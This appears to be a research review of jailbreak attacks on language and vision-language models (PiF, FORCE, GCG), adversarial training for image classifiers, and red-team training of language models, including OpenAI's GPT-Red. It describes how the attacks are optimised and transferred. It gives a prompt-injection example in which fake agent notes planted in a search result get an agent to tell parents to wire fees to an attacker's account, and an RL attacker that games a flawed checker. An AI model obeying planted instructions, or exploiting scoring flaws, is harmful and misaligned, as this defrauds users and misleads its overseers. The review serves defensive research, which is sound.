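The stricter measure also cuts PiF's lead from 26 percentage points to five over ReNeLLM, an earlier attack that rewrites a request and hides it inside another task. ReNeLLM scores 71.6% without the judge and 58.9% with it. These figures come from ReNeLLM's own developers, so the two tests may differ in other ways.

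The results for open models changed between the paper by Lin and colleagues and the thesis. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the success rate fell from 100% to 83.8%, average harmfulness fell from 3.87 to 2.15, and search time rose from 1.4 to 4.6 seconds with BERT-Large. The search in the thesis allows 50 steps instead of 20 and considers 15 replacement words instead of five, so one would expect a higher success rate. The figures for GPT-4 and o1-preview are the same in both.

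These targets date from 2023 and 2024, so success on them is weak evidence about newer models. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, lists an 8.5% success rate under the PiF paper for Llama 3 8B on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Someone should repeat the test before this single figure from an aggregator counts for much.

### Images transfer less well

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 models that accept pictures and text. They looked for universal image jailbreaks, single images that work with many different requests, and found it very difficult to make one that transferred broadly to other models.

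Attack images partly transferred between models that had started from identical weights, when one had received further training or additional data. They failed to transfer between models trained in one stage and models trained in two. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that transfer depends heavily on how a model passes the output of its image-processing part to its language model. Lin cites their study as evidence that attack images fail to transfer even between checkpoints of the same model, but this overlooks the partial successes.

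They also suggest that an image may have too many degrees of freedom. A 336 by 336 pixel colour image has about 339,000 adjustable numbers, while a GCG suffix has 20 tokens, so an attacker can fit an image much more closely to the source model.

### Sharp and flat regions

*FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) explains why image attacks transfer poorly between models by the shape of the loss around a successful attack. If the loss is plotted as height, the attack sits at the bottom of a valley, and another model has a similar valley in a slightly different place. The same image is still near the bottom if the valley is wide (flat), but if it is narrow (sharp), the image is now on the slope, where the loss is too high for the attack to work.

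Suppose the loss is a × d², where d is the distance from its lowest point, and the attack fails when the loss exceeds 0.28. The attack still works after a shift of up to about 0.03 if a = 300, or about 0.06 if a = 75. If the target model's lowest point is 0.05 away, only the attack with a = 75 transfers.

On LLaVA-v1.5-7B, Lin and colleagues changed the pixel values by 0.03 in an unfavourable direction, which raised the loss from nearly zero to more than 0.28 and stopped the attack from working. Changing the model's weights by 0.0002 also broke it. The 0.28 threshold comes from their paper, but the other figures are invented.

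The researchers looked for the cause inside the model by mixing the attack image's internal features with those of an ordinary image, one layer at a time. At layer 31, the attack still worked when 40% of the features came from the ordinary image, but at layer 11 it worked only when more than 90% came from the attack image. The attack therefore tolerates much smaller differences between models in the early layers.

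They also used a Fourier transform to separate the image into ten frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine texture. Up to step 250, the attack depended mainly on broad shapes. By step 750, removing one band of fine texture made it fail. Between steps 300 and 700, the loss on the source model fell from 0.075 to 0.013, so the later steps improved the attack on that model while making it depend on details that another model may process differently. Stopping earlier might improve transfer and save computation, and this would be easy to test.

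### How FORCE widens the valley

FORCE, short for Feature Over-Reliance CorrEction, adds two operations to each step of PGD. The first samples ten images close to the current attack, within 4/255 per pixel value, and adds a penalty to the loss:

penalty = (1/N) Σₙ Σₗ λₗ · ℓₙ / dₙ,ₗ.

Here N is the number of nearby images, ℓₙ is the loss of nearby image n, and dₙ,ₗ is the squared distance between its features and those of the attack at layer l. The penalty is small when the nearby images also work as attacks despite having different internal features. The weight λₗ is largest in the first layers and falls to zero halfway through the model.

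The second operation reduces the influence of fine texture. FORCE removes each frequency band in turn and records the loss. If removing a band weakens the attack more than removing the next lower band does, FORCE scales down the higher band. For example, if removing the lower band gives a loss of 0.4 and removing the higher one gives 0.8, FORCE multiplies the higher band by 0.95 × 0.4/0.8, or about 0.48.

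Lin and colleagues then tested attacks developed on LLaVA-v1.5-7B against other models. A request counted as a success if any of 100 different images got a harmful answer. The answer had to contain no refusal phrase and be rated harmful by a judge model, whereas the main PiF results did not require both. On MaliciousInstruct, replacing PGD with FORCE raised the success rate from 84% to 92% on InstructBLIP and from 53% to 64% on Idefics3. Both models, like LLaVA, use an adapter to connect an image encoder to a language model. On two models that the paper classes as different in design, the rate rose from 5% to 11% (Qwen2.5-VL) and from 1% to 2% (Llama 3.2 Vision).

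An older technique, DI-PGD, achieves most of this improvement by randomly resizing and padding the image during the search, which adds little work to each step. Across the five open targets, with 100 requests each, PGD succeeded 204 times, DI-PGD 230 and FORCE 238. Optimising an image on two source models at once did not consistently help.

Against GPT-5, FORCE succeeded on 1 to 3% of requests within 100 queries, depending on the test set, compared with 0 to 1% for PGD. Each test set had only 100 requests for the commercial models, so FORCE succeeded six times in total and PGD twice. If the two methods were equally good, eight successes would split at least this unevenly 29% of the time. FORCE also led PGD by eight successes to five on Claude Sonnet 4 and by 35 to 30 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Lin and colleagues report an average gain of 70% across the three commercial models, but that percentage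 is based on these small counts.

The comparison also needs a control that sends each request 100 times with an ordinary image, because repetition alone can produce harmful answers. Some of the attacks counted as successes produced mild answers. For example, the GPT-5 answer that the paper reproduces gives harm-reduction advice on using cannabis without smoking it.

### When the extra computation pays for itself

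FORCE takes more time per step than PGD because it also runs the nearby images and the versions with missing frequency bands through the model. Lin's thesis gives 8.43 seconds for FORCE and 2.17 for PGD. A later version of the FORCE paper, which describes the sampling as parallel, gives 2.73 seconds for FORCE. All three figures appear to be times per step. If an attack ran for 300 steps, PGD would take about 11 minutes, and FORCE would take about 42 minutes at the slower speed or 14 at the faster one.

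A team that has the weights of n models can attack each one directly. Suppose a direct attack costs g and nearly always works, as PGD does on its source. Alternatively, the team can spend G once on an image that works on a share t of requests to each model. The direct attack costs g per success, and the reused image costs G/(n × t). Reuse is therefore cheaper when

n > G/(g × t).

The table applies this to the success rates that Lin and colleagues measured on MaliciousInstruct with a single image and a single query. Each row gives the number of models needed if all were as vulnerable as the one named. The calculation assumes that PGD and FORCE take the same number of steps, and it leaves out the computation the targets use to reply.

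| Target | Success with one image (PGD, FORCE) | Models needed, reusing PGD | Models needed, FORCE at 2.73 s | Models needed, FORCE at 8.43 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 53%, 55% | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Idefics3 | 36%, 42% | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 1%, 4% | 101 | 32 | 98 |

FORCE saves no computation on models that resemble the source, because an ordinary PGD image transfers almost as well. On Qwen2.5-VL, it lowers the number of models needed to break even, but a team would still need at least 32. This estimate rests on one success for PGD and four for FORCE, so the true break-even point could be very different. Reuse also finds far fewer weaknesses. FORCE exposed a failure on four of 100 requests to Qwen2.5-VL, whereas a direct attack would probably expose one on nearly all of them.

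Outsiders can't run the direct attack on a closed model such as GPT-5, so they have to compare transfer with query-based methods. Across the three test sets, FORCE sent GPT-5 about 29,400 queries and succeeded six times, or roughly once per 4,900 queries.

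## Why does training an image classifier to resist attack cost so much, and why does the cheap version collapse?

A blue team that uses adversarial training has to generate a new attack on every training image each time the image is used. It can't reuse earlier attacks, because every update to the weights changes the gradients, and an attack made on the old weights may no longer work. A red team attacks a finished network, so it needs no more computation once its search ends.

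Madry and colleagues expressed the task as a formula in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where every entry of δ lies between −ε and ε.

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For one image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ within the perturbation budget that maximizes the loss L. E averages these worst-case losses over the training images, and the trainer looks for the weights θ that minimize this average. If δ had to be zero, this would be ordinary training.

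The attacker's half of the problem is called the inner maximisation, and the trainer's half is called the outer minimisation. Nobody can solve the inner half exactly for a network of useful size, so the training program approximates it with a few steps of PGD. The number of steps largely determines how much computation training needs.

### Eleven times the work

An attack of K steps takes K pairs of forward and backward passes, and updating the weights on the altered image takes one more. Each image therefore needs K + 1 pairs, compared with one in ordinary training. Ten-step training takes about 11 times as much computation as ordinary training, and single-step training takes about twice as much.

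Measured times fit this rule closely. Lin trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, using one RTX 4090 graphics processor. For the small network PreActResNet-18, one epoch (a full run through the 50,000 training images) took 11.0 seconds with a one-step attack, 16.4 with two steps and 59.1 with ten. Dividing each time by K + 1 gives 5.5, 5.5 and 5.4 seconds. For the larger WideResNet-34, the same division gives 49.1, 49.0 and 48.7 seconds.

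Training PreActResNet-18 for the 30 epochs that Lin used takes five and a half minutes with one step and half an hour with ten. Training WideResNet-34 for the same number of epochs would take 49 minutes with one step and about four and a half hours with ten.

### "Free" training

Multi-step training uses only the input gradients during the attack and only the weight gradients during the update, although one backward pass can compute both. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training, which uses both from every pass. It repeats each batch of images m times, each time updating the weights and moving the images one step further in the direction that raises the loss. With m = 8, each batch gets eight attack steps and eight weight updates from eight pairs of forward and backward passes. Training then makes one-eighth as many runs through the data, so the total number of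 passes equals that of ordinary training.

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed this method against others on CIFAR-10. Counting each repetition as an epoch, free training took 13.1 seconds per epoch, single-step training 25.4 and seven-step training 104.9. The ratios are 1 to 1.9 to 8.0, almost exactly the 1 to 2 to 8 expected from K + 1.

But free training took 80 epochs to reach 45% robust accuracy, while seven-step training took 10. Their total times were 17.4 and 17.5 minutes, so free training saved almost no time. Wong and colleagues attribute this to their schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. They raised the rate and then lowered it during training, which helped the other methods much more than free training.

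### A random start

Researchers had tried single-step training since 2014 and mostly given it up because the resulting networks failed against multi-step attacks. Wong and colleagues changed the starting point of the step by first moving every number in the image by a random amount within the budget. Their program then takes one FGSM step and applies the same projection as PGD. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. All six networks were trained on the faster schedule and tested against PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts.

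| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy | Minutes of training |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| "Free", eight repetitions | 46.18% | 20.9 |
| Seven steps | 50.69% | 68.8 |

Wong and colleagues attribute both zeros to the same cause. A step of 8/255 from the original image moves nearly every number by exactly 8/255, so the training images contain almost no smaller changes. A step of 16/255 has the same effect from any starting point. If a number starts 7/255 below its original value, the step takes it to 9/255 above, and the program returns it to the limit of 8/255. A step of 10/255 would leave it at 3/255 above, so training would also cover the inside of the permitted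 range.

Wong and colleagues conclude that single-step training with a random start is as effective as multi-step training, but they compare it with the 45.8% that Madry and colleagues reported for a different network under a weaker test. When they trained their own network with seven steps on the faster schedule, it beat the best single-step network by 4.6 percentage points. The single-step networks were still largely robust. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the researchers used an exact method to prove that a small single-step network resisted every change of up to 0.1 on 96.8% of the images, compared with 96.7% for multi-step training.

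The paper is known for cutting the time to train a robust CIFAR-10 classifier from about 80 hours to six minutes. Most of that saving came from a different network, a faster schedule and lower-precision arithmetic rather than from fewer attack steps. With those changes, seven-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes, 284 times faster than the 4,966 minutes that Madry and colleagues' original program took on the same hardware. Replacing the seven steps with one then reduced the time to 6.3 minutes, a further factor of 2.8.

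### The bill for ImageNet

CIFAR-10 is tiny compared with ImageNet, the usual large benchmark, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Wong and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet with each method, using a machine with four RTX 2080 Ti graphics processors. Free training took 52.2 hours and single-step training took 12.1. Both networks had a robust accuracy of about 43% at a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget. At 4/255, free training reached 31% and single-step training 30%.

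The free run used full-precision arithmetic, while the single-step run used a faster mixture of precisions. With the mixture, free training takes 38.8 hours, so the fair ratio is 3.2 rather than 4.3. Wong and colleagues did not time multi-step training on ImageNet, but by the K + 1 rule, ten steps on the single-step schedule would have taken about 67 hours, or 267 processor-hours. Even in 2020, a university group could have managed that, though not for every new idea.

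### Eighteen updates

Single-step training sometimes fails in a way that Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, robust accuracy against a multi-step attack drops to zero. Accuracy against the single-step attack used in training stays high or even rises, so the failure doesn't show in the training figures. They were able to save some of these runs by testing a few images with PGD during training and stopping when accuracy first dropped. The saved networks reached about 39% and 40% robust accuracy, compared with 46% for a run that had not collapsed.

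Lin closely followed one collapse in a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a random start and a perturbation budget of 16/255. Robust accuracy rose for eight epochs, then fell in the ninth from its peak to nearly zero within 18 weight updates.

During those 18 updates, the number of what Lin calls abnormal adversarial examples rose from 0 to 70. An attack step is supposed to raise the loss, but on these training images it lowers the loss and makes the network more confident in the right answer. To use invented figures, if an image has a loss of 1.2 after the random start, a normal attack might raise it to 1.9, while in an abnormal example the attack step might lower it to 0.3. By the tenth epoch, these examples were about 66 times as common as before the collapse.

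An attack step can lower the loss because the gradient describes the slope only at the starting point. If the loss rises and then falls again within the length of the step, a single large step overshoots the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and finds it. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a collapsed network trained at 8/255. The network's accuracy remained high under a single-step attack of 6/255 but dropped sharply under a much weaker attack of 2/255. The paper calls this "epsilon overfitting", because the network resists changes of particular sizes and fails at the sizes between them.

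Lin describes a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the network further, and the distorted network produces more of them. The timing supports this, because the outputs for abnormal examples became unstable in the ninth epoch, one epoch before the outputs for normal ones. But removing the abnormal examples from training only delayed the collapse, so they seem to speed up a distortion that has another cause.

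### Shortcuts in the early layers

To find where the collapse started, Lin disturbed the weights of one layer at a time and recorded how much the loss changed. When robustness was at its peak, the early layers were the least sensitive. As the collapse began, they became sensitive before the others, and by the end they were the most sensitive. The largest singular values of their weights, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify its input, nearly tripled.

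Lin attributes the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the early layers, a small number of large weights that protect only against the single-step attack. To test this, Lin deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting small weights changed little, but deleting the largest 10% lowered accuracy under the single-step attack by 22 percentage points and raised accuracy under PGD from about zero to 2.65%. The same deletion in the last four layers had less effect.

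This is good evidence that the false defence depends on large early weights, but weaker evidence that those weights were suppressing a real defence. An accuracy of 2.65% is little recovery, since a classifier that gave every CIFAR-10 image the same label would be right 10% of the time under any attack. Deleting more of the large weights raised the accuracy, but a network missing many of its weights does not reliably show what it would have learned without the shortcut.

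### Why training doesn't recover

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) explains why a network that was robust one epoch earlier doesn't recover its robustness. Pan retrained a network with the plain FGSM step at 8/255 and saved both the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. The average moves 0.05% of the way towards the current weights at each update, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates.

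Within one 100-batch interval, the robust accuracy of the current weights fell from 44% to 11%, while their accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. The robust accuracy of the averaged weights stayed between 44% and 46%. Pan then moved in small steps from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along this path, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost about three quarters of its robustness. Training follows the slope of the loss, and the loss is nearly flat here, so little pushes the weights back.

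The result explains why the damage persists better than how it starts. Pan suggests that random noise in the updates moves the weights along the flat direction, but also says that the drift in plain FGSM training has a consistent direction, and that the average eventually follows it.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost nearly all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern in the input that triggers a fixed response. On this view, the single-step perturbation has become a trigger for the right answer. This fits well with Lin's shortcuts, and all of these accounts could be true together.

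### Four remedies and what they add

N-FGSM, by de Jorge and colleagues, uses a larger random start. The noise can reach 2ε in either direction, and the program no longer returns numbers to the permitted range after the step. With a step of ε, a number can end up as far as 3ε from its original value. This makes the training attacks more varied without extra passes, and an epoch still takes 11.0 seconds on Lin's hardware.

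GradAlign, by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, addresses the curved loss directly by adding a penalty when the gradients at different points within the budget differ in direction. This encourages a loss surface that one step can follow. The penalty depends on a gradient, so reducing it requires a backward pass through another backward pass. This raises the time to 36.1 seconds per epoch, about 60% of the time for ten-step training.

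Lin's first method, Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularisation (AAER), adds this penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ₁ · (n/m) · [ λ₂ · C + λ₃ · max(A − N, 0) ].

Of the m images in a batch, n are abnormal. C is the average amount by which the attack lowers their loss. A is the average squared change in the network's output scores for abnormal images under attack, and N is the same quantity for normal ones. The penalty is zero if no image is abnormal. It grows as abnormal images become more common, and as the attack changes their scores more than those of normal images. Training already computes all the outputs that AAER needs, so AAER adds only 0.2 seconds per epoch, or 1.8%.

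Layer-Aware Adversarial Weight Perturbation (LAP), Lin's second method, tries to stop shortcuts from forming. Before each update, it moves the weights a little in the direction that raises the loss. The size of the move depends on the layer:

λₗ = β · (1 − (ln l / ln(L + 1))^γ).

Here l is the layer's number, L is the number of layers, β sets the overall strength, and Lin chose γ = 0.3. In an 18-layer network, the first layer gets the full strength β, the second 35% of it, the fifth 17% and the last about 0.5%. A shortcut that relies on exact values of the early weights would keep failing.

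LAP computes both the input gradients and the weight gradients in one backward pass, much as free training does. It adds 0.8 seconds per epoch, or 7%. Lin also tried a version with a separate backward pass for the weights. At 16/255 with an ordinary random start, that version's robust accuracy was 15.72%, almost the same as the faster version's 15.69%.

### How close one step gets to ten

A fair comparison needs a test that a collapsed network can't pass, and weak attacks are unreliable for this. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack was defeating the network. Lin's main comparison uses AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, three white-box and one black-box. An image counts as correctly classified only if the network gets it right under all four.

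The table gives Lin's results for PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

| Training method | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 42.88% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM | 44.21% | 18.58% | 11.0 |
| N-FGSM with AAER | 44.79% | 20.18% | 11.2 |
| N-FGSM with LAP | 44.97% | 19.55% | 11.8 |
| Two steps | 42.92% | 17.89% | 16.4 |
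| GradAlign | 44.76% | 19.07% | 36.1 |
| Ten steps | 46.37% | 21.98% | 59.1 |

N-FGSM with LAP comes within 1.4 percentage points of ten-step training at 8/255 and within 2.4 at 16/255, and it takes a fifth of the time. For a network this small, that saves about 24 minutes per run. Ten-step training is also more accurate on unaltered images at 16/255, with 67.6% against 63.7%.

Most of the improvement comes from N-FGSM, which doesn't collapse at either budget. Adding LAP improves its results by less than one point. At 16/255, N-FGSM alone had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so a gain of one point could easily be chance. The AAER row comes from separate runs in which N-FGSM alone scored 44.43% and 19.06%, so AAER's gains over it are similarly small.

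Lin's methods matter more where N-FGSM fails. In the LAP experiments, N-FGSM's accuracy under attack fell to 0.00% at a budget of 32/255, and LAP raised it to 8.85%. In the AAER experiments, with the same budget and network, N-FGSM averaged 6.78%, and AAER raised that only to 8.46%. N-FGSM collapsed in only one of the two sets of runs, which shows how much depends on luck.

Single-step methods look worse on larger networks and other data. On WideResNet-34, single-step training with an ordinary random start collapsed at 8/255, although the smaller network had not collapsed at that budget. AAER with N-FGSM prevented the collapse and reached 50.1% accuracy under PGD, against 53.7% for ten-step training. That gap of 3.6 points compares with 2.4 on the smaller network. The small network trained with ten steps was slightly more robust than the large one trained with a single step, at 50.7%, and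 took 59 seconds per epoch instead of 99. The large network was about four points more accurate on unaltered images.

The gap was widest on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. At a budget of 8/255, AAER with N-FGSM reached 47.0% and ten-step training reached 54.0%. At 12/255, the figures were 26.9% and 37.7%. Two-step training averaged 20.7% at the smaller budget and 0.02% at the larger one, so a second step doesn't always prevent the collapse.

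### The price of finding the right settings

The seconds per epoch don't include the time spent searching for settings that work. For AAER with N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, Lin set λ₂ to 1.5 at 8/255, 8.5 at 16/255 and 2.75 at 32/255, and used different values for CIFAR-100. The choice of settings can determine whether the network collapses. With an ordinary random start at 16/255, it collapsed when λ₃ was 2.25 but not when λ₃ was 3.25.

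Six trial runs with AAER take longer than one run of ten-step training. Ten-step training also has settings to choose, but it never collapsed in Lin's tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN. A blue team that has good settings from an earlier project keeps all the time AAER saves, but a team with a new network or new data may lose that time to trial runs.

Teymourian and colleagues make the same objection to earlier remedies, and designed SORA to work with one fixed set of values. It compares the gradient before the attack step with the gradient after it, which the program computes anyway when it updates the weights. From these it keeps a running measure of agreement, v, which is near 1 when the loss surface is almost straight. The largest step allowed in the next batch is

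α* = min(α_max, α₀ / (1 − v)).

The limit is ten times the base step α₀ when v is 0.9. It shrinks to twice the base step if v falls to 0.5, which makes the attack less likely to jump over a hill. Each number in the image then moves by a random amount up to that limit, which also keeps the network from fitting one exact step size. Teymourian and colleagues report that SORA prevented the collapse on all their networks and data sets, including some medical ones.

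A related measure, the agreement between the two gradients, gives an early warning. In one of their runs, it began to fall at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A PGD test at the end of each epoch usually detects the collapse after it has happened. Running ten PGD steps on 1,000 held-out images adds only about 10% to the computation for a single-step training epoch of 49,000 images.

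### The best results so far

Pan uses that test at the end of each epoch to decide whether to repair the network. If robust accuracy on the held-out images falls more than eight points below its best value, the program replaces the current weights with their running average and continues training. The drop never exceeded 6.5 points in healthy runs, and it was always at least 9.6 in the first epoch of a collapse. In one run, a threshold of eight points gave a final robust accuracy of 50.6%. With a threshold of ten, the program replaced the weights one epoch later, when the average was also damaged, and the run ended at 7.9%.

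The underlying training method penalises differences between the network's outputs for an image and for its attacked version. It needs a third forward pass, and a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 hours for the fastest strong methods and about two hours for multi-step training. Without the repair, half of the runs on CIFAR-10 collapsed. A team that started again after each failure would need an average of two runs per success, or 2.1 hours, which is no faster than multi-step training.

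The results below are for 18-layer networks tested with AutoAttack at 8/255. The multi-step networks also use averaged weights, which raised their score on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5%. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet has 200.

| Data set | Best earlier single-step method | Pan's method | Multi-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.10% | 50.45% | 50.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.64% | 27.15% | 26.90% |
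| Tiny-ImageNet | 19.88% | 20.47% | 19.77% |

Single-step training now matches multi-step training on these tests, but the evidence that it does so reliably is weaker. Pan ran the method four times on CIFAR-10 without a collapse, and only one run needed the repair. Pan points out that this result is compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. One unrepaired run also lost its robustness on the test images while its score on the held-out images stayed high, so the repair would have missed the loss.

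AAER does worse in this comparison, which omits LAP, than in Lin's own tests. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM with AAER scored 47.4%, slightly below the 47.8% for N-FGSM alone. On Tiny-ImageNet, the combination averaged 8.7% with a standard deviation of 11.7 points, so some runs must have largely failed. Lin had reported 20.9% there under PGD, with almost no variation. Pan's training schedule is more than three times as long as Lin's, which may have exposed the failures. The baseline figures come from a benchmark that Pan helped to write.

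Under attack, even the best network in this comparison misclassifies about half of the CIFAR-10 images and four fifths of the Tiny-ImageNet images. Larger networks trained on additional images do better but require much more computation.

The networks in these experiments are small by current standards. PreActResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, and WideResNet-34 in its usual form has about 46 million. Lin also tested ViT-small, an image classifier that normally has about 22 million weights and is built from the same kind of layers as a language model. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Lin attacked with GCG, has about 150 times as many weights as WideResNet-34.

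## Can language models be trained against their attackers at full scale?

In Lin's thesis, the attacks and the defences are for different kinds of network. PiF and FORCE attack models that write text, while AAER and LAP protect image classifiers. A third defence, which stops a network from memorising training examples on which it has suddenly become very confident, is also for image classifiers. Lin never applies the thesis's training methods to a language model, and so doesn't use the new attacks to repair a network or test them on the repaired ones.

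A blue team would have to train a language model against its attackers to complete the red–blue cycle that Lin describes. The single-step methods that make this possible with little computation for classifiers don't carry over directly to language models.

### What changes when the input is text

One FGSM step changes a whole photograph and takes about as much computation as three forward passes, while one GCG step replaces a single token and takes about as much as 515. A single replacement also rarely turns an arbitrary suffix into a jailbreak, so training on suffixes made this way would mostly expose the model to attacks that don't work.

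Training also requires a correct output to compare with the model's. An altered photograph of a dog keeps the label "dog", so the program can compute the loss in one pass. For a language model, an attacked prompt may have thousands of acceptable answers. If the model is an agent using tools such as a web browser, it may have to finish a long task before anyone can tell whether the attack worked.

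Text has no natural perturbation budget either. For images, the limit of 8/255 defines the set of altered images that a classifier should resist. A text attacker can send anything, so a model that resists one kind of prompt may fail on another.

### GCG inside the training loop

In *A Standardized Evaluation Framework for Automated Red Teaming and Robust Refusal*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. They also introduced Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), a training method that runs GCG while the model trains. To avoid a full search for each prompt, which would take 256,000 candidate passes, R2D2 keeps a pool of suffixes and carries them over from one weight update to the next, much as "free" training carries over altered images. Before each update, it runs five GCG steps on some of the suffixes, which takes 2,560 candidate passes per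 suffix. It then adjusts the weights to make the agreeable opening less likely and a refusal more likely.

Mazeika and colleagues report that training a model against GCG made it more robust to a wide range of attacks. The protection was strongest against GCG itself. PAIR, whose prompts read like ordinary requests, still succeeded far more often than GCG did.

Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, reduced the computation by attacking the prompt's embeddings, the numbers that represent it inside the model, instead of its words. Their program changes the embeddings in small gradient steps, as PGD does with pixels. Ten steps require about as much computation as 30 forward passes, roughly one eighty-sixth of the computation for R2D2's five GCG steps. Although the altered embeddings match no real text, training on them made models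 of two to seven billion weights more resistant to attacks that use real text, including GCG and PAIR.

Latent adversarial training makes similar changes deeper in the network, to the numbers that pass between its layers. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) reported that it protected models from jailbreaks better than R2D2 did, while using orders of magnitude less computation.

These methods mainly teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and they are less suited to prompt injection, where the text may be harmless in itself. A sentence asking parents to wire a fee to a certain account is normal in a letter from a school, but it is an attack if a stranger plants it in a web page that an agent is reading. Whether the sentence is an attack depends on who wrote it and where it appears, and a small change to the embeddings doesn't represent that well, so training against injections needs an attacker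 that can write convincing text.

### An attacker that learns

Developers were already rewarding models for resisting attacks collected from human red teams, other language models and real use. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues argue in *GPT-Red* (2026) that these collections are too small, so a model learns the patterns in them and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Automated attackers added little variety. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes earlier ones that often repeated known strategies or produced new attacks that didn't work.

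OpenAI then turned to reinforcement learning, which gives each of a model's attempts a score, called the reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains that by December 2025 the company was using this method to find attacks on its browser agent. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a language model that takes the approach much further. OpenAI trained it to attack other language models, mainly by prompt injection.

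In each task, GPT-Red may alter one tool result, such as a page returned by a web search, or a few unimportant files. It may not alter the user's instructions or files with special authority. In one example, a user asks an agent for a PDF agenda for a youth flag-football camp. The attack sits in a web search result and imitates the notes the agent writes to itself while it works. According to these fake notes, the PDF must tell parents to wire their fees to a particular bank account. GPT-5.1 put the instruction in the document, while GPT-5.6 identified the text as an injection and ignored it.

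### One round of self-play

Wallace and colleagues train the attacker and a group of defenders together, a method known as self-play. Each round has seven steps:

1. The training program picks a task, such as a coding job, and one of the defender models.
2. It picks the place where the attack will go and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the agent send a password to an outside address.
3. GPT-Red writes attacks into a file and tries them on the defender. After each trial, it may see what the defender wrote and did, how probable each token was, and the verdicts of judge models.
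4. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and the program discards the trials.
5. The program checks that the attack follows the rules and gives a reward of zero if it doesn't.
6. If the attack is valid, the program inserts it and lets the defender continue the task from that point.
7. The program scores both models and updates the weights of both.

If GPT-Red makes 20 trials (an invented figure), the defender works on the task 21 times, and only the last run trains it. Multi-step training of classifiers follows the same K + 1 pattern, with K attack steps and then one training step. Each of those steps takes one forward and one backward pass through a small network, while each of the defender's runs is an agent's work on a whole task and may take thousands of tokens.

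Wallace and colleagues got enough tasks by converting ones that OpenAI already used to teach its models useful skills. The attacks can appear in emails, calendar entries, web pages, code files and the output of arbitrary software tools. Some tasks involve pictures, which GPT-Red can make by calling an image generator. It once produced a realistic coffee-shop receipt with a malicious web address printed on it.

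### What earns a reward

GPT-Red earns a reward when a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one when it ignores the attack and completes the user's task, so both models can go unrewarded. For example, a defender that refused to open any web page would stop every attack delivered through one, but it would earn nothing for the many tasks it left unfinished.

Jailbreaks need a different score because there is no separate task to complete. A judge scores the defender's answer by comparing it with the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise the score, and the defender tries to lower it. Two filters prevent trivial successes. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and only ask, for example, for a translation. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

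Attackers trained with reinforcement learning also exploit mistakes in the scoring. In one test, the defender's instructions banned "Unicode emojis, symbols, or pictograms". The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues describe exploiting such ambiguous cases as a common trick of their attackers. These attacks technically succeed, but few people would call the results security failures, and a defender trained on them learns the quirks of the checking program.

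### Why one defender isn't enough

In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The reward encourages this, because an attacker that has found one working attack earns nothing extra for finding another until the defender learns to resist the first.

Suppose instead that there are three defenders, each with a different weakness. An attacker that always uses the same trick succeeds a third of the time. To do better, it has to work out which weakness the current defender has and choose its attack accordingly. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an attacker against nine defenders with fixed weights, then trying each successful attack on the other eight. The attacks didn't always transfer, which suggests the attacker had fitted them to particular models.

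OpenAI avoids the poor transfer that concerned Lin by reusing the attacker instead of the attack. One training run produces a model that can write a new attack for each target, including targets it didn't encounter in training. Each new attack still requires new queries, so this doesn't eliminate the computation needed for searching.

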